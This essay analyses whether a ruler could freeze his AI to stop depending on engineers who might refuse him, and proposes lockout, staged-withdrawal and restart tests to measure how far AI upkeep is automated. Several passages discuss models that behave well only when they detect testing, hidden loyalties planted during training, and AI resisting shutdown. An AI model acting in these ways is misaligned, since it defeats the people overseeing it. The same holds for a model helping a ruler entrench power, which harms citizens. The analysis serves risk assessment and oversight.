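The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier versions of Claude. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a longer cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months. It did not know whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's later Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

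Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A real lag of about eight months would still be very short for a ruler who hopes to stay in power for decades.

A ruler who freezes his model also forgoes new abilities he would want for upkeep. On the furniture test, which asks models about photos of partly built furniture, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. An AI that directs unskilled repair workers through cameras needs a similar ability to see what is connected to what. A ruler who froze his model just before such an improvement might have to rely more on skilled technicians until the freeze ended.

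### What free models give citizens and the ruler

Within about a year of a freeze, a citizen with a good gaming computer could have a model roughly as capable as the ruler's. But the ruler would still have thousands of times as much computing power, and he would control the police and the phone networks. He could also ban private AI and search for it, though a file on a home computer is hard to find.

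The greater danger to the ruler comes later, when some citizens have better AI than he does. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an AI monitoring a much more capable one may not understand its intentions or the consequences of its actions. They suggest that a dominant regime might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge, possibly by banning all superior AI. If a regime that froze its AI couldn't enforce such a ban, its surveillance systems would still record citizens' activity but miss its significance.

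The ruler could download free models too. This would keep him within several months of the leading companies without researchers of his own, though it would end the freeze. AISI lists as a benefit of open-weight models that their providers can't change or withdraw them once they are in use, so no foreign company could take a downloaded model away from him. But he would need engineers or AI agents to install it, and his ageing chips might not have enough memory. He would also depend on foreign developers choosing to publish the next release. And he would be trusting the work he had frozen his own model to protect to a model trained by strangers, perhaps in a rival country.

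### When a freeze is stable

A ruler can estimate how long a lead will last. If he is $L$ points ahead on a capability index when he freezes, and his rivals gain $g$ points a year, they draw level after

$$T = \frac{L}{g}$$

years. With a lead of 8 points and rivals gaining 13 a year, he has about seven months. To stay ahead for ten years he would need a lead of 130 points, about four times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Nobody knows whether the index would mean much over such a distance, but no company or country has had a lead remotely like that.

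If AI makes whole economies grow faster and faster, a frozen leader falls behind even more abruptly. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this kind of growth with the formula $E(t) = e^{t^2}$, where $E$ is the size of an economy at time $t$. Suppose one country is one period ahead of another, so that its economy is $E(t+1)$ when the follower's is $E(t)$. The leader's economy is about 20 times larger at $t = 1$ and, if both keep growing, about 150 times larger at $t = 2$. If the leader instead stops growing at $t = 1$, its 20-fold lead is gone by $t = 2$, and the follower's economy is about 150 times larger at $t = 3$. Real economies have never grown like this, and a regime that froze its AI might not freeze its whole economy.

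A leader could hold his position longer by using his AI lead before it disappeared. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country or company at the frontier might secure scarce minerals, chip materials and the best sites for power generation, and use its temporary influence to shape international rules in its favour. A ruler who controlled what his rivals needed could risk freezing his AI earlier than one who only had a better model.

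A regime with no capable rival could keep its AI frozen for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could survive for millions of years, and they are especially confident of this if it accepts complete stagnation. But they assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such AI could build its own chips and robots, so a ruler who froze it at that level would not depend on engineers. Their argument doesn't extend to a ruler who freezes much weaker AI and still needs people to keep it running.

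An international halt would have a similar effect if every rival obeyed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might make such agreements easier to keep, because countries could build automated armies that verifiably obeyed a treaty or have a neutral AI enforce it, but neither arrangement exists. A halt would also have to cover more than chip factories and giant training runs, since DeepSeek greatly improved an existing model with 512 chips in less than two weeks. Enforcing it against small groups would take intrusive inspections everywhere, including in the ruler's own country.

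A state that is isolated and wants little from other countries could tolerate being behind. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which they say almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The suppression was less complete than that, since historians have found that many Japanese farmers kept guns for hunting and scaring animals, but Japan had stopped developing firearms for war. Its rulers could do so for over two centuries because no stronger power tried to force its way in, and they had little control over when one would.

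A state that is behind in AI could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, but this protection might not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a technological explosion might produce missile defences effective enough for a country to attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation.

Comparison with richer neighbours can weaken a regime even without an attack. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI officials running on a fixed model might not lose faith, but the engineers and technicians who maintained them could.

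### Why a ruler might freeze anyway

A ruler who has tested a model for years knows better whom it obeys than he can know whom its successor would obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that no copy would run long enough to develop goals of its own.

Finnveden and colleagues explain that a model is easier to test if it isn't improving. Testers as capable as the model can notice any clue that would reveal the test, and they can recognise harmful actions. A model more capable than its testers might behave well only while it could tell that it was being tested. A regime that never builds a more capable model avoids this problem, because copies of the existing one can test each other. A ruler who wanted some progress could make each model only slightly stronger than the last and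 have several of the older ones check it.

Neither method removes the risk. Finnveden and colleagues accept that constantly resetting all systems would make them incompetent, because they have to learn about their surroundings to act well. They propose frequent resets for short tasks and supervision by other AIs for long ones. Testers also can't simulate every situation, and a model might behave badly only in the ones they missed. It would meet more of these as the world changed. These arguments are about future systems, and nobody has tested them.

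Freezing also avoids a possible threat from the people who would train a new model. They would decide what it learns and might give it a hidden loyalty to themselves or to a rival, which the ruler would probably not know how to find. If only a few people can do the work, he may not be able to choose a loyal team.

Rulers have often accepted weaker armies for similar reasons. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) shows how fear of a coup led Saddam Hussein to promote officers for loyalty and restrict their training and communication. His forces fought badly against Iran as a result. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these restrictions for some units, which then fought much better.

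Saddam could change course because the officers were still there. A ruler who had dismissed his AI researchers would first have to find new ones or persuade the old ones to return. If that took two years, rivals gaining 13 points a year would move another 26 points ahead, more than three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

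## How much earlier could a freezing regime do without its engineers?

Freezing his AI costs a ruler ground against his rivals, but in return he needs fewer people who could refuse to work for him. The claim that he could therefore escape the engineers' check much earlier than a ruler who keeps improving his AI has four premises:

1. Upkeep takes fewer people than advancing AI, and their skills are easier to find.
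2. AI can replace the people who do upkeep before it can replace the people who advance AI.
3. AI that has stopped improving is enough to hold power.
4. The hardware lasts long enough.

The order in which AI replaces people matters most, because the claim is about time.

### What a freeze saves

Suppose machines become able to do upkeep without unwilling engineers at date $U$, to train new models at date $M$, and to make new chips at date $C$. A ruler who freezes his AI escapes the check at $U$. A ruler who wants better models also has to keep his present systems running, so he escapes at the later of $U$ and $M$. If he wants new chips as well, he has to wait for the latest of the three dates. Compared with these two rulers, the one who freezes gains

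$$\max(U, M) - U \quad \text{or} \quad \max(U, M, C) - U.$$

The gain can be zero but not negative. If AI replaces researchers in 2028 and technicians in 2031, a ruler who wants new models and one who has frozen development both need human technicians until 2031.

This assumes both rulers have equally good AI, which stops being true once one of them freezes his. If his model can't do its own upkeep on the day he freezes it, he will still need his engineers ten years later, unless he ends the freeze by installing someone else's newer model. A ruler who kept improving his AI might no longer need his engineers by then, so freezing too early can prolong the dependence it was meant to end.

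### Does upkeep really take fewer people?

Keeping existing AI systems running takes far fewer people than chipmaking, where each of the leading firms employs tens of thousands. The minimum team for training a new model may be a few hundred people, about as many as one large data centre employs, so a regime with five such sites might need more people for upkeep than for research. But most upkeep workers are easier to replace. A ruler can find electricians and mechanics in other industries within weeks, whereas it takes years to train a researcher who can tell which experiments are worth running. Software operators are the exception, because few people have their skills and most of those already work for technology companies.

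### Cotra's order of automation

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, expects AI to replace people in research before it replaces them in production, which for her includes running AI systems as well as making chips. The table gives her expectations as of April 2026. The two parity dates are her medians, meaning she thought each milestone was as likely as not to be reached by then. They are reported in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The other dates follow from the order and intervals in her own post.

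| Milestone | When Cotra expected it |
|---|---|
| Research adequacy: AI alone makes some progress | By about spring 2028, if not already |
| Research parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Early 2030 |
| Research supremacy: people only slow the work down | By about early 2031 |
| Production adequacy | After research supremacy, before mid-2032 |
| Production parity | Mid-2032 |
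| Production supremacy | Later |

On these dates, a ruler could have automated researchers for a year or more while still needing people to repair his data centres. If so, freezing his AI systems would not let him do without human staff any sooner than developing new models would, since either way he would have to wait for machines that can do the technicians' work.

She gives no separate estimate for upkeep, but it will probably be possible before her production dates, because machines that can replace a failed server may arrive years before machines that can run a chip factory.

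Redwood Research puts research parity in early 2031 and a similar production milestone in late 2034. Its production milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's because it also includes everything needed to win a war. The two milestones are about two and a half years apart on Cotra's dates and more than three and a half on Redwood's.

The likely wait is shorter than the gap between the median dates. Each milestone has some chance of taking very long, and these possible delays add up, pushing the later median back by more than the typical wait between the two events. In an example from Redwood Research's own forecasts, two medians are about 3.5 years apart but the median wait is only about 1.75 years. If the wait were also half the gap here, production would follow research by about 15 months on Cotra's dates and a little under two years on Redwood's.

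Forecasts for research have moved earlier since April. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project changed his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The blogger thezvi reports these changes in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

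All these forecasts are about work done at a computer. AI that could do all of it could also do the software operators' work, so researchers and operators would lose their power to refuse at about the same time. The technicians would keep theirs longer.

### Is upkeep easier to automate than research?

Keeping frozen software running is largely routine, because old fixes keep working when the same faults return. But research requires deciding what is worth trying, which AI still does badly.

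Redwood Research's trials in early 2026 offer some support for this view. AI agents did two large software projects that needed no new ideas and that a program could easily check. The agents first wrote tests and then repeatedly improved their work against them, so most mistakes only lost them time. After an hour or two of written guidance and a few reminders, they did what looked like three to 12 months of human work on these projects. On a research task, where they had to improve something experts had already refined, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding how long to pursue each one.

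By this measure, a frozen service looks well suited to AI, because the owner has a simple test for any repair, which is whether the service still gives the same answers as before. An AI operator could try a repair on a spare copy, compare the answers, and change the live system only if they match.

The difficulty is reliability. Redwood expected AI by the end of 2026 to succeed half the time on software tasks of this kind that would take people years, but nine times out of ten only on tasks of hours or days. A researcher can tolerate a low success rate because one good idea makes up for many failed experiments, but an operator who makes the wrong repair can stop the whole service. Redwood also notes that trial and error works less well for software that runs across many machines at once, as an AI service does. Some faults in such a service appear only under heavy use, so a repair could pass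 every test on a spare copy and still fail in the live service.

Upkeep also has an advantage in access to AI. The AIs that are best at AI research will at first exist only inside a few companies. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence on Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. She adds that Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. A ruler who doesn't control such a company would have to wait for a public model, and a public model that can restart servers would probably appear before one that can do leading research.

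AI will probably be able to run a frozen service's software at about the same time as it can do research, or perhaps a year earlier if the ruler limits who can use the service. It will replace technicians later than researchers. The premise that AI can take over upkeep first is therefore strongest when the comparison is with replacing chip workers.

### Three ways to escape the check

Besides automating engineers' work, a ruler could guard against their refusal by shrinking the crew until he can find enough loyal people to staff it, or by having AI direct unskilled workers step by step.

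A ruler could probably get by with a small loyal crew before AI could replace every engineer. In a discussion with Lee of the whole AI stack, including its mines and factories, Cotra says it matters greatly whether the stack needs a million people or a thousand. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. A ruler may already be able to find twenty trustworthy software operators. He would find it harder to vet several hundred people at each data centre, and harder still to vet the outside firms that service the equipment.

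AI-directed workers, with their cameras and earpieces, would probably come next. The AI would need to recognise parts and diagnose faults, but it wouldn't need hands. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra expected AI to be better than any human expert at remote work by the early 2030s. She thought such AI could use human physical labour to build its own robots, and might control enough machines within a year or two to run chip factories and do the repairs. Lee expects it to take a decade or more to go from directing people to replacing them with affordable robots.

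Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra imagines an AI civilisation in which millions of robots do the physical work and people do only the awkward tasks that remain, and she thinks thousands of people could be enough. Lee guesses tens of millions, though he isn't sure, based on jobs scattered over the world, such as work at a particular mine in Chile.

A ruler with a frozen stack could do without most of these jobs. His technicians would work at a few sites, and five large sites with 300 staff each would employ 1,500 people, not counting the power, gas and water workers his cities need anyway. The number needed for upkeep alone is much closer to Cotra's guess than to Lee's, even though her guess was about a far larger system.

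A ruler could replace striking technicians with AI-directed soldiers or office workers within days. Some jobs, such as work on high-voltage switchgear, would remain too dangerous to hand over because a misheard instruction could kill someone. The method also fails if the AI service is down, unless a separate backup can give the instructions. The replacements could refuse too, and Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement, but a ruler who can use almost anyone can replace the few who refuse.

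Robots that can do every repair would come last. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* attributes today's small market to the fact that most humanoid robots can't do much useful work, so people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Making enough robots would be less of a problem for upkeep than for a whole economy. If 1,500 people cover about 330 posts around the clock, 330 robots could replace them. Even if each robot lasted only a week, the ruler would need about 17,000 a year, and Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids.

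Such short-lived robots would keep him dependent on the factory that made them, and a freeze is meant to end that kind of dependence. If they lasted five years, he could stockpile a decade's supply by buying about 660. He could also make the work easier for clumsy hands. Lee suggests, half seriously, that people might redesign machines with bigger knobs.

### Is frozen AI enough, and will it last?

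If AI replaces the officials who might refuse an unlawful order, the companies that supply the AI are badly placed to object in their stead. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that these companies' contracts often forbid them to keep the data that would reveal misuse. Whether a model that never improves could keep a ruler in power depends on rivals and on how quickly opponents learn its weaknesses.

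Frozen AI that could keep a ruler in power by standing in for police officers and officials would have to handle unfamiliar situations well, so it could probably diagnose a crashed server too. Software operators might therefore already have little power over him by the time a freeze could keep him in power. Technicians could keep their power for longer, because repairing a pump requires hands, which a drone doesn't need to patrol a street.

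Whether the hardware lasts until machines can make new chips without people depends on whose forecast is right. At a loss of 9% a year, a regime with twice the chips it needs has enough for nearly eight years. If it froze its AI in early 2030, its chips would last until late 2037, five years beyond Cotra's median for production parity and about three beyond Redwood's. On either forecast, it could then get new chips from machines if it controlled the machines or could buy their output. But if Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI is closer to correct, the chips would run out decades before anybody could make more without people.

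### One regime at three stages of automation

Suppose a regime has one large data centre with 300 permanent staff and 60 software operators, and twice the chips it needs. It reserves the service for its police and army, so it can run the site with about 150 of the staff. These numbers are illustrative.

| Stage when the regime freezes its AI | People the regime still needs | Service lasts if software staff refuse | Service lasts if site staff refuse |
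|---|---|---|---|
| Today's tools | 20 software operators, 150 on site | About two months | Days to a few weeks |
| AI handles software incidents | 5 software engineers, 150 on site, of whom 30 need a trade | About six years | Weeks to months, if AI-directed workers replace the other 120 |
| Robots handle most repairs | 5 software engineers, 20 on site | About six years | About a year |

If a freeze halved Microsoft's incident rate, the best AI agents of 2026 would leave about 58 serious incidents a year for people to resolve. If one in ten of those eventually stopped the service, it would stop about once every two months. If the agents resolved 99% of the incidents that needed action instead of 64%, the service would stop about once every six years.

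With today's tools, the regime would have good reason to fear a walkout. If it took three months to find new software operators, the service would have about a 76% chance of stopping before they arrived. A walkout by everyone on site would also work, because one serious cooling or power fault could stop the service before replacements came. But AI can't yet replace the police and the army, so the regime would also depend on many other people.

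When AI can handle software incidents, the chance of a stoppage during those three months falls to about 4%. The regime would still want a few engineers who could restart everything after a total failure, but it could probably find five it trusted. The site staff would keep their jobs but lose most of their power, because the regime could replace 120 of them with people who follow instructions. The remaining 30 would be electricians, turbine operators and others whose mistakes could be fatal, and they could still stop the service if the regime couldn't replace them.

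In the robot stage, 20 people on site cover four posts around the clock, for high-voltage work, turbines, cooling and robots that get stuck. If a fault that only they could repair occurred about once a year, the service would have a 61% chance of lasting six months without them and a 14% chance of lasting two years. Since the regime could borrow similar workers from the electricity grid within a month, the 20 people on site could stop it only if the grid's workers refused too. At every stage, a strike by the people who supply gas, water and electricity could shut down the site.

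### How much earlier, and who would disagree

A ruler who froze his AI could probably do without unwilling engineers about one to four years earlier than a ruler who insisted on new chips, if Cotra's or Redwood's forecasts are roughly right. He would gain at most about a year, and possibly nothing, over a ruler who wanted better models but no new chips. If Lee is right about robots, the gain over a ruler who wants new chips could be a decade or more, because AI that directs people would arrive long before machines that could run a chip factory alone. Slow progress in robotics therefore strengthens the case for freezing, as long as the chips last.

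These estimates assume that the ruler freezes only after AI is good at upkeep, and that he has enough spare parts and a few dozen people he can trust. To depend on nobody, he would have to wait for robots that could repair turbines and switchgear, and he might lose most of his head start over the ruler who wants chips. The forecasts behind the estimates also leave out a deliberate slowdown in AI development, which could delay every date.

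Lifland would probably object that a difference of a few years doesn't matter. He worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, in which case a ruler could lose control of his AI before he was able to freeze it.

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts are far too fast. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular extrapolations predicted. Repairing a live service is also messy work, so if he is right, software operators may keep their power over a ruler for longer than benchmark scores suggest.

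In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a ruler would need a few fewer engineers each year, rather than being able to dismiss them all at once, and might depend on only a crew small enough to control long before AI could replace its last members.

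## What tests would show that human upkeep is no longer needed?

Forecasts of when machines could maintain an AI system without people differ by decades, and no company has published a test that would show it had happened. AI companies do test for something similar. Their safety frameworks list the abilities in a model that would call for stronger safeguards, and one of these is doing the work of the company's own researchers, rather than that of the staff who keep its systems running.

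### What the safety frameworks measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which its models would meet if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also count if automation was a plausible cause. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that this means progress in what models can do, because researchers might become twice as productive without doubling the pace. The policy also names energy and robotics as fields where automated research could upset the balance of power. For now Anthropic tests its models only on AI research, which it thinks suits current models and is easier to assess. Even a test of energy research would not show whether generators could be repaired without people.

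OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The upper one, "fully automated AI R&D", is reached when there is a superhuman research agent, or when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

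OpenAI's closest category to upkeep is Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which it studies but does not formally track. The category includes a model's ability to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources to "maintain and scale its own operations". The concern is an AI that escapes control, rather than one that can repair its own hardware. A model that copied itself onto rented servers could do much of what the category describes while the cloud company's technicians kept replacing the disks.

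Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and stealth. None of its headings concerns operating or repairing AI systems.

AI could therefore take over the upkeep of a frozen stack without crossing any of these research thresholds. OpenAI's newer proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, has the same gap. It suggests limiting how far AI may surpass people, judged partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A ruler who froze his AI below the limit would comply, however few engineers he needed to maintain it.

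One reason for the gap may be that OpenAI formally tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. A data centre that no longer needs technicians causes no immediate harm, but if a ruler used that independence to entrench himself, the damage could be very hard to undo. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security.

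### Why a benchmark score is not availability

Benchmarks of AI operators measure the share of faults they repair, whereas availability is the share of time a service works. At 99.9% availability, a service may be down for

$$8{,}760 \times 0.001 = 8.76$$

hours a year. One unrepaired fault can use that up. If the AI fails to fix a fault at ten in the evening and an engineer fixes it at eight the next morning, the service has been down for ten hours.

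Suppose $n$ faults a year would each stop the service. AI repairs a share $p$ of them in $d_A$ hours each, and people repair the rest in $d_H$ hours. The yearly downtime is

$$D = n\,[\,p\,d_A + (1-p)\,d_H\,].$$

Without human engineers, the first fault that the AI can't repair stops the service permanently. This happens after an average of $1/(n(1-p))$ years, where $n$ is the number of faults a year and $p$ is the probability that the AI can repair a given fault. The table uses illustrative values of 12 faults a year, 15 minutes for an AI repair and 12 hours for a human one.

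| Share of faults AI repairs | Downtime a year, with people on call | Availability, with people on call | Average time until the service stops, with nobody to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 54 hours | 99.4% | 12 weeks |
| 90% | 17 hours | 99.8% | 10 months |
| 99% | 4.4 hours | 99.95% | 8 years |

The best AI agent repaired about 64% of the faults in one hard benchmark. A service that used this agent and had people on call would still work more than 99% of the time, so its availability would be a poor measure of how long it could run without them. That time also depends on how often faults occur, which a benchmark can't measure because the researchers cause the faults themselves.

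Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for AI operators by how it was obtained. Benchmarks show which system is more accurate, but not how well it handles naturally occurring faults. Replaying past incidents makes the faults realistic, but the testers know how each one ended. A trial deployment shows that people use the system. Only a controlled comparison on a live service that measures both recovery and harmful side effects shows that the service runs better.

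### Locking everybody out

Large internet companies already break their own services on purpose. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off randomly chosen servers, and ran it during working hours so that engineers were there to respond. Google has held regular disaster drills since 2006, some of which simulated an earthquake cutting off its headquarters. These exercises test whether engineers can restore the service. To find out whether the service needs engineers at all, a company would have to run the drills without letting anyone intervene.

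The simplest test is to lock everybody out and see how long the service lasts. The testers first decide what level of service counts as working. They then suspend the engineers' logins and building passes, keep requests flowing, and count the days until the service falls below that level. Microsoft's undersea data centre was a partial version of this test, because nobody could touch the servers but engineers still managed the software from shore.

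Some people would have to stay during the test for safety. For its strongest models, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. The testers could keep staff who are allowed to stop the service but not repair it.

A short test without failures is only weak evidence that a service will run reliably for long. If a service fails at random at an average rate $\lambda$, its chance of running for a time $t$ without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/t$. A 90-day run without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average time between failures is at least 30 days. To show that the average is at least a year, testers would need three years without a failure, or three months without one at each of 12 similar sites.

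Using 12 sites is quicker, but it would miss faults that take years to appear, such as an expired certificate or corrosion. Automatic restarts can also hide a problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service that keeps storing data in memory and never clears it. Restarting it helps only until the memory fills up again.

### Withdrawing staff in stages

Cotra's test in Planned Obsolescence, dismissing all the technical staff at once, would be reckless for a service that people depend on. It would be safer to remove the staff gradually. A company could cut the crew at one site from 20 people to ten, then five, two and none, and compare it with a similar site that kept all its staff. The people removed would stay on paid standby and step in only if the service fell below the agreed level. The minimum crew is the smallest one that kept the service above that level. If the company also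 recorded side effects, this would be the kind of controlled comparison that Zhao and colleagues found missing.

Each stage has to last long enough that an incident needing people is likely to occur. By the earlier estimate, AI operators on a frozen service might leave about one incident every six days for people to handle. At that rate, a two-week stage would have a 10% chance of no such incident, and the human crew might look unnecessary by chance. A four-week stage would cut that chance to about 1%.

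A planned withdrawal would still understate the effect of a walkout. Staff who know the date can finish overdue repairs the week before, and the company can choose who stays. Colleagues on standby might answer questions by phone, which the testers would have to forbid or count. Some neglected maintenance would cause problems only after the trial ended.

### Counting the people who matter

At the end of her discussion with Lee, Cotra called for a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing what people and robots do at each stage. She asked, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?", and wanted to track the number over time. She suggested starting with how much of the physical work machines already do at TSMC and in power generation.

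A map of upkeep alone would be much smaller. For each layer, from the model to the power supply, investigators would list every task and ask what would happen if nobody did it for a day, a month or a year. For each layer and period, they would then count the people whose absence would bring down the service before anyone else could learn their work. Repair tickets, login records and gate records would show who actually does the work, including outside contractors. Anthropic already plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work for security reasons, and similar logs of operations would make the count much easier.

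A rough count of essential people would be enough, because Cotra mainly wants to know whether the stack needs thousands or millions. The harder problem is that people cover for one another. Two engineers may each seem dispensable because the other knows the same system, but the service would stop if both left. Asking about one person at a time would undercount the people needed, so investigators would have to ask about whole groups.

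### Years of spare hardware

The stock of spares is the easiest of the five measures to calculate, because companies already record what they store and what breaks. If a site has $S_i$ spares of part $i$ and uses up $F_i$ of them a year, its stock lasts

$$T = \min_i \frac{S_i}{F_i}$$

years. The minimum matters because the scarcest essential part sets the limit. Suppose a site has 3,600 spare accelerators and uses 1,800 a year, 60 spare network switches and uses 20 a year, and four spare coolant pumps and uses eight a year. The accelerators would last two years and the switches three, but the pumps would run out in six months.

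The owner could often buy ordinary pumps elsewhere, so it makes sense to calculate a separate figure for parts that only a few companies make. Either figure could be badly wrong if old parts began to fail faster, as happened with Titan's GPUs. Neither figure accounts for whether anyone is available to install the spares, or whether the spares still work after years on a shelf.

### Restarting from a complete shutdown

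For the last measure, the testers would switch off a whole site, including the AI that operates it, then restore the electricity and give no other help. They would record the hours until the service was working again, or how far the restart got before it needed a person. The AI couldn't repair anything while it was off, so the restart would depend on scripts or a separate backup.

American rules already require similar tests, in which certain power plants regularly show that they can start without electricity from the grid, though with operators there to help. These plants are needed to restart the others after a blackout. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had practised switching off whole data centres and regions, and it credited these drills with helping it restore services smoothly. But it had never practised losing the network that connected its data centres, which is what failed in the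 outage.

A planned shutdown is an easier test than a real outage because programs have time to save their work and close properly. The site might also depend on unnoticed connections to other sites that are still running, for example to check passwords. The testers would have to cut these connections and repeat the test with a sudden loss of power.

This is also the most dangerous of the five tests. A system that can always bring itself back is harder to turn off, and OpenAI lists resisting shutdown among the abilities it is concerned about. The testers should therefore keep control of the site's electricity, with a cutoff the AI can't reach.

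### Who could run the tests

Only the owner of a data centre can lock out its staff or switch it off, so companies would have to run these tests or allow others to. The Uptime Institute already certifies data centres, and its review of operations covers staffing. Government institutes and METR have experience testing AI inside companies, but not testing cooling systems. A government that used AI in its armed forces could also require these tests of its suppliers.

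Outside testers have played a smaller role in measuring automation than in other areas. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but OpenAI's system card listed no outside tests for self-improvement. METR's later work at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive evidence. Google DeepMind's framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

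Companies would have good reasons to keep many results secret. Stocks of spare chips reveal how often a supplier's chips fail. Restart procedures would help attackers, and a list of essential people would help a rival hire them or a ruler threaten them. Anthropic's published risk reports have redactions that can cover the organisations it works with, which here would include the repair firms a count should list. A company could publish only rounded totals for each layer and show the details to an inspector. Companies sometimes publish commercially sensitive results anyway, as OpenAI did with its progress on perplexity.

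Staff might object too, because a successful test would show their employer that it could survive without them. By taking part, they would help measure, and perhaps weaken, their own power to refuse.

### What outsiders could watch

Outsiders can follow some signs without a company's cooperation, but each could change for reasons unrelated to automation.

| Public sign | Where to find it | What else could explain a change |
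|---|---|---|
| Technicians per megawatt | Tax agreements, planning documents, company job figures | Outsourcing, larger sites |
| Length of outages at night and on holidays compared with working hours | Status pages, independent outage monitors | Better-staffed night shifts |
| AI that changes live systems without approval | Published studies, product documents | Companies allowing it only for easy faults |
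| Number, price and working life of repair robots | Makers' announcements, trade data | Sales for research or publicity |

Stargate Abilene is forecast to have about 300 staff. If it had 150 five years later, with the same capacity and the same use of contractors, machines would probably have taken over some of the work.

Cotra and Lee also discussed which signs would change their minds about robots. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. Lee would watch the humanoids' cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

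Humanoid robots are a less reliable sign of automated upkeep at a few large sites than of automation across the whole economy. A ruler needs only a few hundred machines, which could be specialised arms that swap cables or pumps, and sales that small might not show up in any statistics. Companies also publish job figures partly to win tax relief and local support, but a government running its own AI at secret sites would have no reason to publish any.
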